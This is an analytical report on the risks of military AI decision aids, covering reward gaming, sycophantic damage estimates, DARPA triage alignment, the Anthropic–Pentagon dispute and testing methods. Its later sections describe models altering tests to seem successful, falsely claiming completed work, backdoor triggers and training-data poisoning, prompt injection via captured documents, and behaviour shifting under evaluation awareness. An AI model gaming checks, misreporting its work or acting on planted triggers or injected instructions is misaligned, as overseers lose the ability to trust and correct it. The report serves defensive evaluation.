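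The problem has become more pressing since late 2024 because developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which directly rewards a model for completing tasks. According to CNAS, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had pronounced tendencies to game their rewards, while later models from both companies were more capable but misbehaved less. The tendency can grow or shrink from one version to the next, so a buyer has to check each one.

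### Goal misgeneralisation and the wrong enemy

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In another early experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour either goal.

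As a military example, Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine an aid whose developers reward decisions that agree with existing doctrine and which then performs poorly against an enemy with irregular tactics. The example is a little awkward, because agreement with doctrine is already a poor thing to reward. A cleaner case would be an aid rewarded for winning simulated battles, all against an armoured enemy that uses conventional tactics. If the side that followed doctrine won every battle, the aid's test scores would be the same whether it had learned to win or to follow doctrine.

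Against fighters who travel in civilian cars and avoid battle, the two goals call for different plans. A decision aid that has merely lost accuracy might produce erratic plans or report low confidence. One that has learned to follow the manual will keep producing orderly plans, including artillery fire on the place where a conventional enemy would put its headquarters. Staff may find these plans reassuring because they resemble the ones taught at staff college.

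The remedy differs from the one for specification gaming. Moving the coin around during training might have helped the agent, but a better reward would not have. For a planning aid, someone has to list what stayed constant across the training battles (the enemy's equipment, the terrain, whether civilians were present) and add battles in which these differ and the standard plan loses.

### Sycophancy in a damage estimate

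Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can arise because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a decision aid may understate collateral damage when an accurate estimate would hinder the mission.

A model can slant an estimate toward what the user wants without saying anything false. Suppose an officer writes that he has to hit a building before noon and asks for an estimate of civilian harm. Phone signals suggest three people are inside, and housing records suggest nine. In his force, a strike expected to harm more than five civilians goes to a higher commander. If the model relies on the phone signals, it can cite a real source, and its estimate of three lets the officer decide for himself. If he had written that he doubted the strike was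 worth it, the same model might have used the housing records.

The best protection is to calculate the estimate in software that never receives the officer's message, using a fixed formula and fixed rules for choosing the inputs. If a language model has to choose the inputs, a tester can submit the same building twice, once with a message from an eager officer and once with a message from a reluctant one. The tester should repeat the trial, because language models vary from run to run and a single difference between the two estimates may not come from the officer's message.

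### Observed failures and inferred ones

Researchers have observed these failures in experiments, and some also appear in ordinary use. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, occasionally altered the tests in a coding task so that it seemed to have succeeded, even when told not to. The military versions of these failures are still inferences from such cases. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are not an example, since misclassifying an aircraft is a failure of reliability. Vietnam is a closer example, although people gamed the measure there, not an AI system.

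Outsiders would struggle to find a real case of a targeting aid gaming its reward, because they would need to know what its developers rewarded, and forces and their suppliers have good reasons to keep that secret. The inference is also stronger for some systems than for others. Training that rewards confirmations will push any aid to some extent towards easy targets. Sycophancy is a concern mainly where a language model produces, selects or summarises the figures, and doesn't affect a hand-written blast calculation.

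### Choosing a detection threshold

Even when a decision aid has the right aim, someone still has to decide how much confidence to require before it flags something. A detector of military vehicles, for example, gives each vehicle a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of military vehicles it flags, and its specificity is the share of civilian vehicles it doesn't flag. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

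In an invented example, a force tracks 100,000 vehicles, of which 1,000 are military and 99,000 are civilian. Its detector can run at either of two settings.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.5% |
| Military vehicles flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Military vehicles missed | 100 | 400 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 4,950 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 55% |

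A supplier could truthfully advertise the loose setting as "95 per cent specific", even though 85 per cent of its flags would be civilian vehicles. There are so many civilian vehicles that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. The share of correct flags also depends on where the force uses the detector. In a city where only 0.1 per cent of vehicles are military, the same software on the strict setting would flag 60 military vehicles and about 500 civilian ones, so only 11 per cent of its flags would be right.

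The loose setting finds 300 more military vehicles than the strict one but also flags 4,455 more civilian vehicles, about 15 for each extra military one. It therefore makes sense only if missing a military vehicle is at least 15 times as bad as flagging a civilian one. Engineers can measure the error rates, but they have no special knowledge of how much worse one error is than the other. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, also treats each decision as a combination of an estimate of how likely a patient is to need emergency care and a value judgement about how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. The researchers elicited the two separately, and in some trials they gave the model a specific ratio in plain language.

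A reasonable ratio depends on what happens after a flag. If a drone takes a second look, the driver of a civilian van is not harmed, and a commander could easily defend a ratio of 15 to 1. If the flag puts the van in a strike file, 45 per cent of the files will be on civilians even at the strict setting. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. It does not set a percentage, and using either setting in the table is not enough by itself to meet that duty.

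The setting also affects how much verification is possible. The ten analysts in the earlier example could check 80 nominations a day, so they would need about two weeks for the strict setting's 1,095 flags and more than ten weeks for the loose setting's 5,850. Someone who picks the loose setting without adding analysts has in practice decided to check most vehicles less carefully or not at all. A commander should make that decision with legal advice, and make it again when the aid moves to a new area.

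### DARPA's In the Moment programme

Many military decisions involve several trade-offs at once, and a threshold settles only one. Since 2022, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been trying to describe how a trusted person makes such decisions and to give an algorithm the same priorities. DARPA's *In the Moment* page says the programme investigates whether aligning AI with individual people affects their willingness to delegate high-stakes decisions to it. "Alignment" here means deciding as a particular person would, which may not match the force's intended objective.

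The programme started with battlefield triage, where medics must choose whom to treat first and experts often disagree. The original plan borrowed from medical imaging, where researchers can check whether an algorithm's outline of something on a scan falls within the range of outlines that experts draw when no one knows the true boundary. DARPA (2022) proposed to give trusted people and an algorithm the same hard scenarios and compare their answers in a similar way.

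*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presented an early dataset from the programme. Cognitive scientists wrote its 62 scenarios to test six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. In one scenario, six casualties arrive at a field hospital that has one experienced medic and one novice. The experienced medic can treat three patients well and leave three to the novice, or share all six with the novice and give each a moderate chance. The researchers labelled the first choice as high risk aversion and the second as low.

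The prompt defined an attribute and specified whether the language model should show a high or low level of it. In the most successful version, the software asked the model five times to act on the target level and five times to act on the opposite level. Each of the first five answers counted as a vote for the option it chose, and each of the other five as a vote against. The measure of success was "alignment accuracy", the share of answers that matched the label for the target.

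Without such instructions, Llama 2 13B, the largest model in the study, matched high targets 49 per cent of the time and low targets 51 per cent. With instructions and repeated sampling, those figures rose to 83 and 86 per cent. Falcon 7B hardly improved overall, and its accuracy on high targets fell from 61 to 47 per cent. The models were small even for the time, and the dataset has only three scenarios for protocol focus and six for fairness.

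Kitware, a contractor on the programme, later changed the method. In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), a language model scores each option on each attribute, and the software then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option whose scores are closest to the target profile. If the target for risk aversion is 0.8 and two options score 0.7 and 0.2, the software picks the first. An overseer can at least see the scores and the profile separately and dispute either one.

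McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested whether people trust an algorithm more when it resembles them. They measured 64 military medical staff on four attributes, including whether the staff favoured patients from their own unit and whether they favoured patients who bore less blame for the situation. The participants then saw decisions by algorithms that resembled them to different degrees. Trust rose with resemblance, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so resemblance accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When the participants had to choose between an aligned algorithm and an unaligned baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time.

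The choice was between two algorithms, so that figure doesn't mean that medics would hand over 85 per cent of their decisions. The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, also has a target of 85 per cent, but Kitware has described it in two ways. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the target as raising the preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60 to 85 per cent. Its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, which would be a much more ambitious target.

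*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI's triage decision matched the participant's own. Explanations raised trust mainly among participants who already agreed with the AI.

British and American researchers tested the method at two UK military sites in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement by the British defence laboratory Dstl, medics worked through mass-casualty scenarios on a desktop and then in virtual reality. They reviewed decisions they believed another medic had made and said whether they would delegate to that person. The researchers told them only afterwards that an AI had made the decisions. The announcement gave no results.

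By 2026, the programme had shown that a prompt can shift a model's choices towards a given profile and that people somewhat prefer an algorithm that decides as they do. Its second phase extends the work to cybersecurity and aims to delegate decisions with the human off the loop.

### Why a matching profile does not make a decision right

These measures do not test whether a decision was good. Hu and colleagues treat low fairness as just as valid a target as high fairness, even though low fairness can mean favouring one's friends or people of high status. A model given that target gets a perfect score if it reliably favours them. The measure is sensible for studying whether a model can be steered, which was the researchers' aim. A force that adopted it as a standard for buying triage software would need another measure to decide which way to steer the model.

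*ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates the same kind of software with a case in which a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The baseline model treats the thief first because of his injuries, but once its developers set it to value moral desert, it treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit". In war, that reasoning would appear to be illegal. The ICRC explains that there must be no distinction among the wounded on any but medical grounds, which seems to rule out giving priority to one's own unit as well as to the blameless. DARPA's researchers could fairly answer that they measure these tendencies because real medics have them, and that some of their scenarios involve equal injuries. But the tendencies are still biases, and software that copies them can apply them to every patient in a theatre of war.

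The findings on trust make this more worrying, because the civilians in the pilot study trusted the AI more when it repeated their own choices, even though they had no training in triage. An aid that matches its user's profile is therefore likely to seem most trustworthy to a user whose mistakes it shares. This is close to sycophancy, but developers would have built it in on purpose.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that anyone who delegates should weigh an agent's accuracy and the range of actions open to it as well as its values. For example, an algorithm could have exactly the same priorities as a medic and still misjudge which casualties are bleeding internally.

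Supporters of the approach can fairly reply that a model without a stated profile still has leanings, which nobody chose, and that in triage somebody's priorities have to break the ties. It is better to write those priorities down where others can object to them. Whose priorities to use remains an open question even at DARPA (2025), which told prospective contractors that "we need to understand what to align to". The most defensible use would be to remove every option that the law or medical protocol forbids and then match a profile among those that remain. For example, good medics differ on whether to stay with a patient or search for others, and no rule settles the choice. For targeting, the same order would put the law and the rules of engagement first and a trusted commander's tolerance for risk second.

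### Helpful, honest and harmless in a headquarters

Militaries that build a decision aid on a commercial language model also inherit the aims the developer trained into the model. Developers have often trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. CNAS points out that national security work routinely conflicts with all three aims, because it involves withholding information from people without clearance, deceiving adversaries and using force.

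A decision aid in a headquarters might get the following requests in one day. An analyst asks why drones may not fly over a certain village. An informant lives there, which she isn't cleared to know. Telling her could get him killed, so the aid should say that it can't answer. A planner then asks for fake radio messages that will make the enemy expect an attack in the north. Such ruses are lawful, and the aid should write the messages. But when the commander asks whether the enemy has fallen for the ruse, the aid must answer honestly and say that the evidence is thin. Later, an officer asks which munition would destroy a bunker without damaging the school behind it. If the aid refuses because the question is about weapons, he may choose a cruder munition on his own.

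Simply removing the civilian training would be a mistake, because the force needs its decision aid to be more honest with its own staff than a chatbot usually has to be. The model's behaviour should instead depend on who is asking and under what authority. The model can't establish either from the conversation, because anyone can type that they have clearance. Access controls outside the model have to supply the user's identity and the orders in force, and secrets that a user may not see are safest if they never enter the model's input.

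It is uncertain how well training can separate authorised deception from unauthorised deception. CNAS cites experiments in which models that learned to game their rewards also became more prone to sabotage and deception in other settings. This wider effect did not appear when researchers presented the gaming as acceptable during training. By analogy, a model might learn to write false radio traffic without learning to mislead its commander if its training makes clear when deception is allowed. This extrapolates a long way from a result about reward hacking, so a force would need to test it directly.

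Developers have started to write detailed specifications of whose instructions take priority and which limits always apply. For a military decision aid, someone must decide which uses of secrecy, deception and force belong in the specification, and the company that supplies the model may want limits that the military does not accept.

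## Agreeing who sets the model's limits

A commercial language model passes through several organisations before it reaches a headquarters, and each can change how the model behaves there. The developer trains the model and writes a usage policy. The ministry signs a contract, often with an integrator, a company that builds the model into a larger platform. The integrator adds its own software, and the ministry adds its settings. An officer then types a request.

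| Layer | Who can change it | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, by supplying a new model | A refusal, yes; a change of emphasis, probably not |
| Usage policy | The developer, unless a contract fixes it | Usually not, because the model behaves the same |
| Contract | The ministry and the supplier together | Not until someone briefs the staff or access ends |
| Integrator's software | The integrator | Seldom, because its instructions to the model are usually hidden |
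| Ministry's settings | Officials who administer the system | A blocked file, yes; a changed threshold, probably not |
| Prompt | The user | Yes, but not how it combines with the hidden instructions |

People often confuse the first two layers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three protections on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the detection software records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

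The usage policy for the Pentagon banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see what staff typed. An officer who broke the policy could still have received an answer. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had roughly the opposite problem in 2025. The commercial version of Claude they were using refused some of their prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed it.

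Omissions are harder to trace than refusals. Suppose an analyst asks for every vehicle seen near a bridge, and the aid lists nine of the ten in the database. The model may have learned in training to leave out doubtful sightings. The integrator may have told it to keep answers short, the ministry may have restricted one report to officers with a higher clearance, or the aid may not have counted a truck 300 metres away as "near". The analyst can't tell from the list which of these happened. An engineer could find out by asking the model alone the same question and then adding the other layers one at a time, but only if the contract gives the ministry access to each layer.

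### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

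In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make the model available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

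Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and the company feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also held that dropping the limits would contradict its values, so better test results might not have settled the matter.

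Neither ban would stop Claude from ranking foreign targets for an officer who chooses among them, as most decision aids in this field do. It is harder to tell whether a ban applies when an officer approves eighty recommendations in a shift without examining any. The developer could reasonably call this autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon could as reasonably disagree.

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the final break. In a staff memo reported by the news site The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival, and the court's account of the facts does not include OpenAI's contract. If the memo is accurate, OpenAI did ask for some protection, but a different kind from Anthropic's. A software safety layer might block a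 request, while a contractual ban only gives the supplier grounds to complain afterwards. Under Hegseth's order, any developer that has signed a new contract since January should also have accepted the lawful-use clause.

### The government's measures

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products could let someone sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably.

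The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. He formally designated the company under two statutes on 3 March. A day later Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

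Michael had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, that the company had grown hostile in the press, and that it wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that the last charge referred to a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would reasonably think that having to call for permission gave the company a veto.

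Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it.

### Two courts and two answers

Because the designations rested on different statutes, Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March, along with the orders Trump and Hegseth had announced on 27 February. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States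 Department of War*.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had dropped its argument that the company could interfere with a deployed model. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. The government argued instead that a future version could already be compromised when delivered. Lin found that the statute targets covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over contract terms, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from other suppliers.

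The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticises the ruling but gives the court's reasoning. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. It also cited Claude's past refusals of government requests, which Anthropic had since resolved.

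The rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. The statute at issue in San Francisco covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. The statute at issue in Washington ends with "otherwise manipulate", which the majority read as requiring no malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words indicate a different kind of threat. The courts also disagree about the government's motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the designation followed from the failed negotiations and was not caused by Anthropic's public statements.

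On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December 2026, so one designation remained in force and the other was void.

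Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of press coverage. The same page cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Michael also said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans would be much wider than the two limits Anthropic refused to drop in the negotiations.

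### The case for leaving the limits to the government

Defenders of the Pentagon's position can argue that Congress and the courts should define what the military may do, because voters can remove a government that misuses force or surveillance but not a company's chief executive. On this view, a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes a share of public authority without answering to anyone outside the company. The argument doesn't depend on believing that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

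There is also an operational argument. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will be available, which she can't if its permitted uses depend on how someone at the supplier interprets a phrase at the time. Each additional supplier makes this harder. A platform that combines models from four companies could have four definitions of "autonomous", and staff would need legal advice to work out which component may handle which request.

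The government's worry about poisoned updates also deserves more weight than Lin gave it. She noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model and that officials had not explained why that was not enough. But tests can miss behaviour that only a planted trigger sets off, and a developer is well placed to plant one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May. She was right, but the same is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other. The risk of poisoned updates is therefore a better reason to tighten control of all updates than to exclude one company.

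The limit set by "all lawful uses" can also change, because the Pentagon writes Directive 3000.09 itself and can revise it. Surveillance law may take years to address a new technique, and a use can be lawful in principle even when the model isn't good enough for it.

### The case for letting a developer decline

A developer has seen its model fail in tests that no customer has run. If the developer knows that the model confuses ambulances with troop carriers in poor light, it can reasonably refuse to sell the model for firing decisions, much as a parachute maker can refuse to certify its product for twice the tested load. Amodei told the Pentagon that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations.

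A model's unreliability is a good reason to refuse its use in autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can run its own tests, and if a later model passes them, this objection no longer applies. Unreliability is a weaker reason to refuse mass surveillance. Claude might gather too much information by mistake, but a perfectly reliable model would make mass surveillance easier, so that refusal has to rest mainly on values.

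A company may refuse to sell because of its values, and the buyer can then go elsewhere, which Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) fully accepts. The two cases are compatible up to this point but conflict over what a government may do to a supplier beyond taking its business away. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between contractors and Anthropic was the least defensible measure, and the government's own lawyers conceded that it had no basis in statute. The narrower designation is harder to judge. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that if the mere ability to manipulate a product makes its supplier a risk, the label could also apply to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills.

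### Writing limits that someone can check

A ministry can avoid much of this trouble by settling the limits before its staff depend on the model. The contract should limit the purposes the model may be used for, such as by banning domestic surveillance, because the same search technique can serve a lawful foreign investigation or an unlawful domestic one, and the model may be unable to distinguish them. Access rights and confidence thresholds should go in the ministry's settings, so that officials can change them without renegotiating the contract.

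The limits should be worded so that an auditor can observe whether they are met. A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" leaves room to dispute whether a weapon is autonomous when one officer gives eighty approvals. A clause requiring a named officer to approve each strike, after seeing evidence that the model did not produce, is easier to check. Someone with the right clearance must do the checking, since a supplier in Anthropic's position can't see how the military uses its product. An inspector inside the ministry could tell the supplier once a year whether staff had kept to the limits, without disclosing any operation.

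It also helps to record why each limit exists. A limit based on the model's unreliability can lapse when a new model passes a test that both sides agreed on in advance. A limit based on the developer's values will remain, so a ministry that can't accept it should buy a different model at the start.

### Refusals during an operation

Suppose an officer asks a decision aid at two in the morning to calculate blast effects for a building beside a school, and it refuses. He needs to be able to get the calculation from other software or by hand, without having to phone the developer. The aid also needs to make its refusal plain. A model that gives a partial answer without marking it as partial is more dangerous than one that refuses, because the officer will assume he has the full result.

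Sending every refused request automatically to a more compliant model is unwise, because some refusals will be correct and the less cautious model would handle the requests that most need caution. A duty officer should first look at the reason for the refusal, which in this case might take a minute. The log should keep both the request and the refusal so that engineers can find out which layer caused it.

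Exceptions to a contractual limit need separate handling because the model might not refuse a request that breaches the limit. If the contract permits exceptions, two named officials, one from each party, should agree on them before the operation starts. If they haven't agreed on an exception by then, the planners should keep to the limit.

### Who approves a new version

Claude models on Pentagon systems don't change once installed. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The military therefore decides when to switch. How well this protects it depends on how well the old and new versions are compared, and average accuracy is a poor basis for that comparison.

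In an invented example, the old and new versions of a model each answer 900 of 1,000 archived cases correctly. The new version corrects 60 of the old version's errors but makes 60 new ones. Analysts who have spent a year learning where the old model fails will look for mistakes in the wrong places. The official who approves the update and the users should all see the 60 new errors.

That official should come from the force, not the supplier or the integrator, and should have the authority to keep the old version until an operation under way has ended. The integrator's hidden instructions need the same approval, because one new sentence in them can change the output as much as a new model does. Delay also has a drawback, because the old version keeps its known faults until the new one is approved.

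### When the supplier is gone

In the Anthropic dispute the customer ended the relationship, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. A supplier might also go bankrupt, change owners or withdraw over a disagreement. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the ministry can lose access to it the same day. A copy on the ministry's own systems keeps working, though without updates and perhaps without a legal right to use it.

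Replacing the model takes longer than installing a new one. Suppose an integrator has written 40 sets of instructions for one model, and each set takes a tester two days to check and adjust for another model. Four testers would need 20 working days, or about a month. That fits within the six months that Trump allowed, but only if the replacement has already passed security vetting. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, so a force that starts looking for a second supplier after the first has left could be without a cleared model for a year.

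The force also has to know where the old model is in use. Under the designation that survived, contractors may have to find and report every use of Anthropic's products in their government work, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members had no clear guidance on products and services that included work done with Claude's help. A ministry can require each contractor to keep a list of the models behind its products. It can also keep its own copies of the instructions, test cases and logs, and run the second model on a small share of real work every month so that staff have used it before they need it.

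## Testing for faults before the system is fielded

An official who approves a decision aid, or a new model inside one, relies mainly on test results. Armed forces usually collect these in stages. The developer tests each component, engineers test the components together, and ordinary troops then use the whole system in realistic conditions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against a standard. Someone outside the test organisation usually decides whether to field the system, and also weighs operational need, cost and schedule.

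### Why the methods for written rules don't carry over

Suppose a program must refer a strike to a higher commander whenever it expects more than five civilian casualties. A tester can't try every number, so she divides the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike. She tries one number from each group, and then five and six, because programmers often make mistakes at the boundary. If the results are right, she can be fairly confident about three and forty as well, since the same line of code handles them and she can read that line.

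Conventional testing misses faults too. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery in Dhahran from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. After about 100 hours without a restart, the battery's clock was off by about a third of a second. But engineers could trace the failure to one calculation and correct it in every battery.

A trained model has no written rule that a tester can read to predict its output. The output depends on millions of numbers set during training, or trillions in the largest models. If a detector recognises a tank at dawn and at dusk, the tester can't infer that it will recognise one at noon in snow, because no rule makes it treat the three pictures alike. She has to try a large sample of cases and count the failures.

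### What 3,000 successful trials prove

If an aid fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly rule out any value of p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The highest value left is about 3/n, so 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 in 100, and 3,000 put it below about 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. That confidence level means that an aid with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the 3,000-trial test only about 5 per cent of the time.

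At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an aid that makes 1,000 recommendations a day would fail once a day on average. The test does not show which recommendations will be faulty.

The test can also reject good systems. An aid with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, three times better than required, would fail at least once in 63 per cent of such tests. Testers can allow for this by choosing at the start a longer test that permits one failure, since one failure in about 4,750 trials supports the same claim as none in 3,000. But if they add trials whenever the aid fails, they can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

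Each trial also needs a known right answer. If analysts must establish it by hand at 45 minutes a case, the ten analysts in the earlier example would need nearly 38 working days for 3,000 cases. Software can score archived cases with known answers overnight, so testers like to reuse them.

### When the calculation stops working

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the cases the aid will meet in use. Suppose testers make 3,000 pictures from 100 scenes by changing the angle and the brightness. If the aid always treats the 30 versions of a scene alike, the testers have only 100 independent trials and can claim only that the failure rate is below 3 in 100. Even a correlation of 0.2 between versions of a scene would make the 3,000 pictures equivalent to only about 440 independent ones.

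If testers reuse the same cases on successive versions, developers who see which cases failed will adjust the decision aid until it passes them. A perfect score may then show only that the aid has learned those cases. Testers need a reserve of cases that the developer never sees, and they have to replenish it.

The force may also move into conditions that few of the test cases covered. If 2,900 of the 3,000 cases come from open country and 100 from towns, a test with no failures still allows a failure rate of about 3 in 100 in towns. At 1,000 cases a day, that could mean 30 failures a day once the force moves into a town.

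Failure rates estimated from random tests are least reliable against an adversary, because he can choose the cases the system faces. For example, a pattern of netting might make the detector label a missile launcher as a bus, but appear in only one ordinary scene in a million. A random test of 3,000 scenes would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, while an enemy who discovered the pattern could put it on every launcher he has. Forces therefore also need a red team, a group that tries to make the aid fail. Its findings don't yield a failure rate, because they depend on the team's skill, time and access to the system.

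### Faults that ordinary tests can miss

An enemy who gets material into the training data can teach a decision aid a subtle error, such as classifying a certain make of military truck as civilian. If testers draw their cases from the same data, the aid's wrong answers will be marked correct. A large dataset may not offer much protection. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and it is unclear whether more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant. Testers can reduce the risk by taking their cases from a separate source and asking for a record of where the training data came from.

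Enemies can also manipulate the inputs once the aid is in use, for example with false radar signals. Language models receive instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a sentence hidden in a captured document can act as an order to the model. Richard and colleagues point out that a document can pass a format check and still be unsafe to read. The test has to include hostile material in every source the aid can search.

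Planted triggers are harder to find, because the aid behaves well until the trigger appears. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models with such triggers. One wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further training meant to remove it. This suggests that a clean test is weak evidence that a model has no trigger. It doesn't suggest that triggers are common in commercial models, because the researchers planted these themselves. A buyer may learn more from finding out who could alter the model during training than from running many more trials.

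A misaligned aid, like the one that lists parked trucks, can also pass if the test counts confirmed targets. Some misbehaviour also appears in ordinary use. When OpenAI examined conversations representative of real use, it found that GPT-5 sometimes made claims that its own written reasoning contradicted, including claims to have done things it hadn't. This happened in 2.1 per cent of the model's reasoning responses, down from 4.8 per cent for the earlier o3. At that rate, a headquarters receiving 1,000 answers a day would get 21 such responses, though the rate there could be higher or lower than in these chatbot conversations.

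A language model may also recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated this more than 80 per cent of the time in some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. This awareness seems to affect the model's behaviour, since Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with it.

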